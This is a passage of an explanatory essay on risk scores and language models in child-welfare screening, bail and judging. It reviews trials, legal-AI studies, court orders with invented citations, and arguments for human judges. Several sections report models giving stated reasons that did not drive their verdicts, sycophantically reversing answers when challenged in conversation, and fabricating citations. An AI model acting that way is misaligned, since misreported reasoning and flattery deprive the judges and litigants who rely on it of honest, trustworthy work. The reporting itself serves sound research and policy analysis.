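| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. None of the six changes meets that standard alone, but all are in the same direction. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The share of children with extremely high index values fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%. Chance alone would be much less likely to produce that drop, but the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

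The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score reduced harm, but poor evidence of how much. The margin of error for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Removals and repeat reports to the hotline did not change significantly.

The researchers had some ties to the people who built the tool, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. The centre supplied the scores and the record of which group each family was in, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. They did not specify in advance how to combine the six into an index, but the other methods they tried also pointed to less harm.

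### Better choices without following the score

Teams seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate among those with similar scores. They did not investigate more children with high scores. The total number of investigations stayed about the same, and so did the rate at each level of risk.

An invented example shows how Grimon and Mills could detect this. Suppose there are two groups of 100 reported children, each with 20 in serious danger, and a team can investigate 30 in each group. Without the score, the team investigates 8 of the 20 and closes the other 12 cases. With it, the team investigates 11 and closes 9. Hospital records will later show less harm among the closed cases in the group with scores, even though nobody visited those children. Because families were assigned to the groups at random, the difference must come from the team's choices.

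In the real trial, when teams had the score, harm among children whose cases they closed at the first report was 0.06 standard deviations lower, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams did not have the score. The investigators did not see the score, so a high number is unlikely to have made them look harder.

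When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". This may be because the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed since the last report. Nearly all the reduction in harm came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted 15 minutes or more.

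This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the finding about harm. The researchers chose the word lists to match ways the tool might redirect attention, and the differences were small. The screen also listed a score for every child in the household, which could prompt a note-taker to mention siblings without improving the discussion. A reminder to look at family history might have had some of the same effect without a score.

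The evidence on disparities is weaker still. When teams did not have the score, Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families suffered more harm than others. These gaps appeared to shrink by at least half when teams had the score, but the changes could be due to chance. Teams without the score were also about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. That gap almost disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and the comparison splits them into four groups.

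### What the score might have done alone

Because the law settles some cases whatever the family's history, the trial could not include a group in which the score decided. Grimon and Mills simulated one by supposing that the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They then compared this rule with what teams had done without the score:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would close |
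|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off |
| **Team closed the case** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded outcome |

The assumption in the top right, that every investigation the rule would have skipped was unnecessary, favours the algorithm. The benefit in the bottom left is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. Teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm, even under this favourable assumption, unless one investigation reduced harm by more than a standard deviation. That would be about twice the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. Above that level, the two did about equally well.

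However, the differences were within the margin of error throughout. The paper concludes that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone, but for children's health it shows only that they do better than people alone. The simulation is clearer about which families the rule would have selected for investigation, because working that out doesn't require guessing the benefits. The rule would have sent investigators to Hispanic and low-income families more often than the teams did.

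A milder policy would leave most decisions to the team but require an investigation at the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the team closed, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score and only 0.1 above when it could. Requiring investigations might have caught many endangered children when teams could not see the score, but it would have added little once they could.

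### Following the score in Northampton County

A second randomised trial found a benefit that arose in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When a score was added to the usual records, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to this group. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no sign that racial disparities grew.

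In Northampton, the agency directed more help and intervention towards the children with the highest scores, as the designer of such a tool would expect. The Colorado teams changed which children they investigated, but did not favour those with high scores. The type of decision may explain the difference. A Colorado team had to judge whether a new allegation justified a first visit, which a family's history cannot settle. Northampton supervisors were deciding how much attention a case needed, and past trouble may be a better guide to that.

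A fall in later reports is also weaker evidence that children are better off than a fall in hospital visits would be. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so placements could reduce reports without helping the child. Reports also depend on who is watching. In Colorado, repeat reports from the police fell by about 12% when workers had the score, while those from schools rose by about 8%, though both changes could be due to chance.

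Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had a similar problem with its own tool. The first version predicted both removals and repeat reports. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that later versions dropped repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

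### Effects that faded

The benefits may not last. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that adopted a similar score in December 2021. Screening teams there had one hour for up to four reports. Because of a technical limit in the case system, morning teams could see the score and afternoon teams could not, which created a rough natural experiment.

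Teams given the score investigated somewhat fewer lower-risk families and sent more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive, informal track. Decisions about high-risk families hardly changed. The effects were small and mostly occurred in the first months, even though recorded use of the tool rose over time. Workers may have learned to predict the score and applied it without looking, or they may have looked at it and made the same decisions as before. Either explanation fits the data. Virginia's judges also reacted less to their risk score over time.

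This study deserves much less weight than the trials. The dataset has about 130,000 observations, but the main analysis of team decisions uses 6,845. Timestamps from before the tool was introduced were unreliable, so the researchers could not check whether morning and afternoon sessions had always differed. Once the tool was in use, morning teams sent 48% of their cases for investigation and afternoon teams 37%, although their cases had the same average score. That gap is in the opposite direction from the reported reduction, so the result depends on which cases the analysis includes and how it adjusts for differences between them. Vaithianathan also develops tools of this kind.

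Haim and Vaithianathan write that if workers are free to ignore a score, it may soon stop affecting their decisions, but enforcing it reduces their discretion. They suggest that agencies presume high-risk families need an investigation and require a team to give reasons for closing the case. Allegheny County already has a rule of this kind.

### A default decision in Allegheny County

Allegheny's tool uses a wider range of records about a family than Colorado's, including those from courts, jail and other county services. A screener makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. When the score is above 17 and the household has a child of 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice in place of the number. The default is then to investigate unless a supervisor explicitly approves closing the case.

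In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Staff could lawfully have closed any of them. About half involved a Black child, in a county where 13.5% of the population is Black.

| Gap in investigation rates between Black and white children | Before | Reduction |
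|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Reports with scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |

The overall gap between Black and white children fell sharply when the tool arrived, then partly returned. Among the highest scores, where the default usually applied, the reduction lasted. This supports the idea that a default influences workers for longer than a score they can disregard. It also shows that a gap can close for reasons other than fewer investigations of Black children. The pattern suggests that the tool led to investigations of many high-risk white families whom screeners had previously missed.

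The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about half, or 1.7 percentage points, though this result does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. To help rule out the effects of other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of reports that the county must investigate by law. The screening decisions had no such comparison group, so some other change in 2016 could have contributed to the figures in the table.

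The study also measured mistakes, counting a case as missed if a screener closed it and the agency removed a child within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. Investigations that led to no removal became less common overall but more common among families with the highest scores. Some of those families may have benefited from the visit, while others went through an intrusive investigation they did not need.

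Allegheny also provides rare evidence on whether a score leads officials to make more similar decisions. Before the tool, some of the 29 screeners in the analysis investigated Black families far more often than white ones, while others showed little difference. Afterwards, these gaps varied much less from one screener to another. This is encouraging, but it covers only racial gaps, not how strict each screener was overall. Some screeners may also have had large gaps by chance, since the analysis included those with as few as 20 reports in a period.

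Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the Allegheny tool under contract, still work with the county, and have interests in a data analytics company. The county also hired two Stanford researchers who had not developed the tool, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate it. The results in their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) suggested that the score made decisions to investigate more accurate, particularly for white children, but the study had only 17 months of follow-up and could not reliably detect modest effects.

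### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used a fault in Allegheny's software to check whether screeners would accept a miscalculated score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners' decisions moved closer to the score after the tool was introduced, but screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

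Counting overrides is no substitute for this kind of test. The screeners did better than the judges whose sentences had shifted with miscalculated guidelines. They had the allegation and the family's records in front of them, so they could notice a score that did not fit. The test was fairly limited, though, because the fault affected a small fraction of reports and the wrong score was usually close to the right one. It also does not show that screeners would catch an error that appeared in the records too, such as another person's arrest in a parent's file.

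### What critics object to

The advocacy group NCCPR (2019) calls the Allegheny score an invisible "scarlet number" attached to a child. It cites Virginia Eubanks, author of *Automating Inequality*, who describes such prediction as poverty profiling. It also cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, an NCCPR board member, who extends the argument to race. The group also objects that the models predict terrible harm for many children who never suffer it.

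The complaint about false alarms is partly right. Even among children with Colorado's top score, about half do not go into foster care within two years. The score would be a terrible basis for removing a child, but workers use it to help decide whether to visit a family, and without scores they also investigate many families needlessly. How serious the false alarms are depends on how much harm a needless visit does, which neither the scores nor most of the evaluations measure.

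The evidence from Allegheny and Colorado goes against the critics' prediction about race, though large racial gaps remained in Allegheny. Their objection about poverty has more support. In Colorado, following the simulated rule would have meant investigating low-income families more often than workers did. Haim and Vaithianathan also cite research on 121 American counties, where tools used during investigations narrowed racial gaps but may have increased intervention in poor families, with no clear reduction in later maltreatment reports. In another study they cite, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties of one state, while disparities fell in others.

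According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon stopped using its child protection algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned a planned tool partly for similar reasons.

### Why support helped more here than in bail courts

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people given an algorithm's advice did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people. This is probably because people who know more than the tool, and know where their advantage lies, are better at judging when to rely on it.

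The Colorado teams had the allegation, and everyone on them knew that the score did not include it. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information outside the formula, but they used it badly.

Dane County fits less well, because the judge there did better than the tool's recommendations over a wide range of values but showed no clear improvement with the score. Even when a person knows more than the algorithm, the score has to provide something they lack if it is to help. The Dane County judge had already heard much of the record from the prosecutor, while Colorado's score condensed hundreds of facts that a team would otherwise have had only a few minutes to find and weigh.

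Colorado's workers also decided in groups and had to agree, so a worker with a hunch about the score had to persuade the others. The trial offers little direct support for this explanation. Equity seemed to improve more in larger teams on some measures, but children's health did not clearly improve more, and the county did not assign workers to teams at random.

The true effects in Dane County and Colorado could be closer together than the headline results suggest. Dane County's trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Colorado's main result was only just statistically significant.

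Grimon and Mills suggest that a score may work better with people if it uses less information. The formula left out the allegation, so workers clearly had to assess it themselves. Adding it would probably improve the forecast, but workers might then find it harder to tell which of their concerns the score already reflected. The trial did not test a fuller score, so it cannot show whether the gain in accuracy would outweigh that loss.

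## Language models that draft or decide cases

A language model can read the hotline allegation that Colorado's risk score left out, along with a police officer's statement, the lawyers' written arguments and a transcript of the hearing. Many of the facts that only the human could see, U in the earlier notation, then become part of X. For example, a model could take into account that the Harris County defendant was in custody elsewhere if someone had typed that into the file. It would still depend on a person to ask the defendant the right question and write down the answer.

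A language model reads the whole file, so irrelevant cues (ε), such as an officer's turn of phrase or the order of the two sides' arguments, may also change its result. A conventional score cannot react to such cues, because its developers choose its few inputs.

A language model can also return several pages instead of a score, setting out the facts, discussing the law and reaching a conclusion in a form the judge could sign.

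### Why the written reasons may not explain the result

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasons written after the verdict therefore cannot have produced it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the verdict, but so can parts of the file that the reasons leave out.

Suppose a model recommends jail and gives two missed hearings as the reason. Someone then changes only the defendant's address in the file, and the model recommends release. The address affected the recommendation, although it was not among the stated reasons. An auditor has to change the input and run the model again to discover this, because even a careful reading of the reasons would not reveal it.

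In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran 24,000 trials in which models decided legal disputes. They noticed that the models occasionally named a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just given.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, a law professor who has run several experiments on AI judges. Posner argued that published opinions give the "official story" of a decision, which may differ from the judge's real motives. Models trained on those opinions may therefore learn how judges justify decisions but not how they make them.

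Good writing is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people graded 60 model answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The grades for thoroughness were almost unrelated to whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08). In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models were tested on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. The examiners said one model's work looked legitimate until they read it carefully. On average, the models scored 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning.

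In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that legal interpretation by language models is "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". They argue that fluent text is not enough to make an interpretation legitimate. This objection would apply even if the models were usually right, so evidence of their accuracy would not answer it.

### Models and judges on the same cases

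Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Changing the instructions did not make the model behave more like a judge.

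GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. Posner described a later experiment in which participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some factual and legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner did not take this as a clear victory for the models, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Ignoring sympathy is a strength when deciding which state's law applies, but not in every decision. Virginia's judges, for example, had a defensible reason for going easier on young offenders.

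Other models do react to sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, and found a larger "virtuous victim effect" than in people, meaning the models were more inclined to judge someone favourably for having suffered a wrong. Prestige in general had slightly less effect on the models than on people, and credentials had much less.

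The most direct test of consistency comes from Israel. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) compared sentences from 123 retired judges with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models with no examples, with a few examples, and with a request to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers treat that average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence, and infer that models with the right instructions can sentence more accurately than judges.

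The finding about consistency is useful, but the inference about accuracy is weak, because a measure of closeness to the average mostly rewards low scatter. In the invented court described earlier, three judges gave a robber 27, 42 and 39 months, an average of 36 with a standard deviation of about 6.5. Software that always gave 30 months would be 6 months from the average, so it would pass the Israeli test. If the right sentence were 42 months, the judges' mean squared error would be 78 and the software's would be 144. If the right sentence were 24 months, the software would do far better than the judges. The test cannot distinguish these situations, because nobody knows the right sentence.

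Comparisons with real decisions have a similar problem. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study from the University of Haifa, found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those that courts had imposed, and significant agreement between models. But a model that added two years to every sentence would still correlate perfectly with the courts. In another Haifa pilot, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the human decision in 56% to 68% of 150 parole cases, and all of them leaned towards rehabilitation. This leaning could be a bias in the models or a correction of excessive harshness in the human decisions.

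Models that give consistent answers can also share a bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how people and 26 models answered 25 questions about whether some conduct was reasonable, a test that courts apply in many areas of law. The models' answers generally followed people's, but were more uniform and more favourable to governments and corporations. The models also sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Because the government is a party in a benefits appeal, a bias of this kind could disadvantage every applicant while making the decisions look consistent.

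### A test with known answers

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested laypeople, experienced lawyers and language models on a legal question with a checkable answer. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a dispute in which the missing term would matter, and asked for a prediction of what the contract had said. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

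The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than people did. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. When the researchers changed other terms in a contract, the models' predictions shifted as those changes implied, which suggests that the models were not just repeating standard terms.

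This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement with judges is, because the answers can be checked against the signed contract. But predicting what two companies wrote is a narrower task than deciding how long someone should spend in prison. The lower accuracy on unusual terms also suggests that models may do worst in the cases that most need individual attention.

### Asking again, changing the order and arguing better

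Suttle and Lillis tested whether a better advocate could change a model's decision. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, and some of these used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

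Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each should win about half the time if the quality of its arguments makes no difference. Persuadability measures the departure from half:

persuadability = |w₁ − w₂| / 2n

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200 = 0.25.

Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the most and least persuasive advocates met, the stronger won 63% of the time before one judge model and over 90% before another. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reported the study with the description "very persuadable", which fits some models better than others. Before the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the stronger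 advocate won about 60% of the time on average. Chance also inflates the lowest figures a little. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge model that ignored the arguments would still appear to favour one advocate by about 4 percentage points.

A judge should be open to persuasion by better arguments. An advocate model won slightly more often against a copy of itself when only it had a summary of the arguments from the real case, so legal substance had some effect. All the judges in the experiment were models, and human judges may be just as easy to persuade. But a party who cannot afford a good advocate is worse off whether the judge is a model or a human.

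Resistance to persuasion can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had one of the lowest persuadability scores with minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in trials between the advocates with the largest gap in persuasiveness, GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of them, about as often as a coin toss would. It seems to have resisted the stronger advocate because it could not tell which argument was better.

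The researchers also asked each model to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. The first three rows below show the versions with more reasoning:

| Judge model | Decisions that changed with the order | Most common answer, no arguments | Implied disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 92% | 8–15% |
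| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 93% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 97% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% | 72% | 28–40% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If Gemini gives its usual answer 92% of the time in every case, two runs will disagree in 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 of pairs, or about 15%. If it is evenly split in a few cases and never varies in the rest, two runs will disagree in 8% of pairs. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments changes the models' answers more often than ordinary instability would. The evidence supports this for Claude and GPT-5.1, but Gemini might have changed its answer just as often if the researchers had asked the same question twice. Running the same arguments again in the same order would settle this, since it would account for any effect the arguments themselves may have on a model's stability.

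A model therefore has its own version of occasion noise. An agency can reduce it by fixing the software's random choices, so that the same file always produces the same answer. But two applicants with equivalent cases will rarely have identically worded files. Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Jonathan Choi, who argues that models' legal judgements are highly sensitive to the wording of the question and the choice of model. The models in the table date from late 2025 or soon after, and newer ones may be more consistent.

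Even a perfectly stable model could be wrong every time. In the human rights study, three models graded answers that people had also graded. The models ranked the set-ups consistently, but their rankings followed a pattern the models shared rather than the human graders' judgement. An agency that checked one model's decisions by asking two others could likewise mistake agreement between models for evidence that the decisions were right.

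### How judges use language models

Judges already use language models, mostly for tasks other than deciding cases. *Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit organisation that supports state courts, summarises interviews with 13 American judges in October and November 2025. The judges came from ten states and every level of court. They used AI to save time on repetitive or low-risk tasks, make drafts easier to read and summarise rulings for the public. All said that judges must remain "the deciders". They worried about invented facts and citations, confidentiality, and young lawyers who might never learn the work.

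The NCSC chose these judges because they were early adopters of AI, so they are probably keener on it than most of their colleagues and may also be more careful. Posner said in the April 2026 lecture that surveys suggest a majority of federal judges use AI tools in some way. Posner also described a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this in a published opinion, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

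### Rulings with invented citations

Some uses have led to serious errors. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in public education. The law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that his order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, misquoted the legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that the state's lawyers objected and Wingate replaced the order without explaining the errors. A second federal judge later admitted that staff had used AI on a faulty order in an unrelated case.

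Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes the explanation Wingate eventually gave. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and the court had published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each case cited.

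More than a year later, in October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a later injunction in the same case and ordered another judge to take over. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the court called the original order a "botch job". Wingate's court had maintained that the errors were clerical and did not affect its legal reasoning, but the appeals court thought they could make an observer doubt the lower court's impartiality.

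A judge who does not use AI can still issue a ruling that cites invented cases. In a Georgia murder case, the trial judge signed an order refusing a new trial. The state's chief justice said that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point they were cited for. The prosecutor had submitted a proposed order, and the non-existent cases had appeared in the prosecutor's earlier brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both documents. According to Dechert, an Oklahoma judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself, and that an order he wrote cited two cases that do not exist.

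These examples cannot show how often AI puts errors into rulings. Invented cases are also unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look them up. If a draft leaves out an important fact or gives too much weight to one side's evidence, nobody may ever notice.

### AI arbitration

Models may decide cases in private arbitration before they do so in public courts. The parties to a contract agree to have an arbitrator settle their disputes, and they can agree to use an AI one. Posner pointed to a platform from the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, as part of a trend that could make decisions much faster and cheaper. The association introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in documents. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award.

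Its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, was previously chief justice of Michigan. Feiner writes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that in that role she dealt with complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. A model can go through every document and issue without running out of time, so it might reasonably be expected to help with these problems.

Some companies want to replace human arbitrators with AI. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that their product, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling it, so its performance needs an independent test. The saving could still matter to a small business that would otherwise have to abandon a valid claim.

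Arbitration is a poor guide to public decisions because it depends on consent. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that companies could write a "Choice of Model" clause into a contract, naming the model that would help to settle a later dispute. A defendant at a bail hearing has no such choice, and a consumer who clicks through standard terms has little more. Nevertheless, Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that public courts in several parts of the world have adopted automated adjudicators.

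### How a draft affects the judge who signs it

Law clerks drafted many opinions for judges to sign long before language models existed. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a model helps to write while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. The judge's actual control depends on how strongly the draft influences the decision.

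The court cases above show that errors can remain in a draft when a judge signs it, but not whether the judge would have decided differently without the draft. The study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines is more informative, because judges' sentences moved in the direction of the mistakes. A draft may influence judges more than a number does, because a judge who rejects a finished opinion has to write another one, whereas a judge in Kentucky could reject a recommendation by writing "flight risk".

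Checking a draft is also harder than it looks. Wingate's rule about printing every cited case will catch an invented case, but it will not reveal that the draft left out a witness. To notice the omission, the judge has to read the file, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. At the end of November 2026, the federal judge William Matthewman was still advising colleagues in *Judges On AI* (2026) on how to vet their staff's use of AI.

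Arguing with a model may not give a judge an independent check on its decision. Suttle and Lillis gave models an argument against their own earlier decisions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the argument, it changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials. When the same argument came as a reply in the original conversation, it changed its answer in 55% to 66%. This may reflect sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in conversation (6% to 11%) than with the argument alone (17% to 19%). One model could therefore be much more likely than another to agree with a judge's objection, whatever the objection's merits.

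Researchers could measure a draft's influence by giving many judges the same file, with a draft in favour of the applicant for one randomly chosen group and an equally well-written draft against the applicant for another. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second found for the applicant, the choice of draft would have changed the result in 20 cases out of 100. A third group with no draft would show which of the two drafts had more influence. To find out whether drafts reduce noise, the experiment would need several files, with every judge in a group receiving the same drafts. Some drafts should contain a known error, because judges who all accepted the same mistake would still appear perfectly consistent.

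## Why a person should answer for the decision, and what the law requires

Many lawyers and philosophers would still want a person to make the decision, or at least to answer for it, even if careful tests showed that a language model decided cases with fewer mistakes and less noise than judges. Their arguments concern equity, hearings, reasons, mercy and blame, and greater accuracy would not fully answer any of them.

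### Equity and individual justice

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why a good law can give a bad result. Laws have to be general, so lawmakers write them for the usual case, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong for a particular one. When lawmakers did not foresee a case, a judge should decide it as they would have if they had known about it. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

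The form that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems is a modern example. The answer was literally true, and a computer could have applied the rule to it without error, but anyone who knew why the question was asked would have seen that the answer was misleading. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* defends human discretion partly because a reviewer can consider facts for which the software has no field.

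Language models weaken this argument somewhat, since a model could also read a note about the amputation and spot the problem. But setting a rule aside also takes authority, which the law gives to certain officials, and a manager or a higher court can ask them to defend each exception they make.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that individual justice is a reason to involve a human, separate from catching errors or preventing discrimination. Individual justice here means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical formula cannot do this, because its forecasts all come from what happened to earlier people. Suppose 500 past defendants had the same nine answers as the person in court. Adding a tenth factor might narrow the group to 60 who resemble the defendant more closely,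 but the forecast would still describe those 60 people.

People generalise too, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A judge who doubts a defendant's excuse is usually relying on experience of other people's excuses. In Harris County, short decision trees reproduced most of the decisions made by most magistrates, so a human decision does not guarantee individual attention. Binns also accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency. If officials never compare cases, two similar applicants may get different results, and unpredictable decisions are hard to plan around.

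### A hearing and reasons

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. Recipients had to be able to speak for themselves, since many could not put their case well in writing. The person deciding had to be impartial, give reasons and identify the evidence they relied on.

One defence of this right is that a hearing makes decisions more accurate by bringing out facts missing from the file. The Supreme Court gave accuracy a central place six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because those cases depended mostly on medical reports. By the same reasoning,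 a very accurate algorithm could weaken a person's claim to a hearing. The other defence, which better predictions do not affect, is that people deserve a chance to answer before the state acts against them, even if their answer changes nothing.

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, makes a similar argument about reasons, which Legal Theory Blog presents in *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). De Oliveira holds that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to their case and can defend it. Statistical tools cannot supply this justification, however accurate they are, because they produce correlations rather than reasons. AI could therefore support the judge's reasoning but not replace it.

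This argument is more convincing for a risk score than for a language model, which can write at length about a particular case. For a language model, the argument depends mainly on requiring a human author, but law clerks already draft many of the opinions that judges sign. Posner's remark that opinions give only the "official story" also casts doubt on the value of a human's reasons. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites a reply from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg that the law requires reasons because human decision-makers are hard to read, not because anyone expects an accurate account of their thoughts. Written reasons give the losing party something to challenge on appeal, whatever the judge's real motive was. A model's reasons could serve that purpose too, provided someone had to defend them and could change the result.

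### Mercy

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules would justify. A formula can include leniency, for example by taking off points for youth, but that leniency is part of the rule, and everyone with the same facts receives it automatically. Mercy requires someone who has the power to be harsher and chooses not to use it.

If a judge spares a defendant because she cares for a disabled parent, another defendant in the same position has an equal claim to mercy, and the mercy starts to become a rule. But if the judge's reason would not apply to anyone else, the mercy looks arbitrary.

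The Virginia evidence shows both problems. Judges were lenient with young offenders for a reason that the legislature could have built into the score, but among defendants with high scores, their leniency also favoured white defendants. The case for letting judges show mercy is therefore strongest in circumstances that nobody foresaw. If judges had to record their reasons, a court could at least check who was benefiting.

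### Someone to blame

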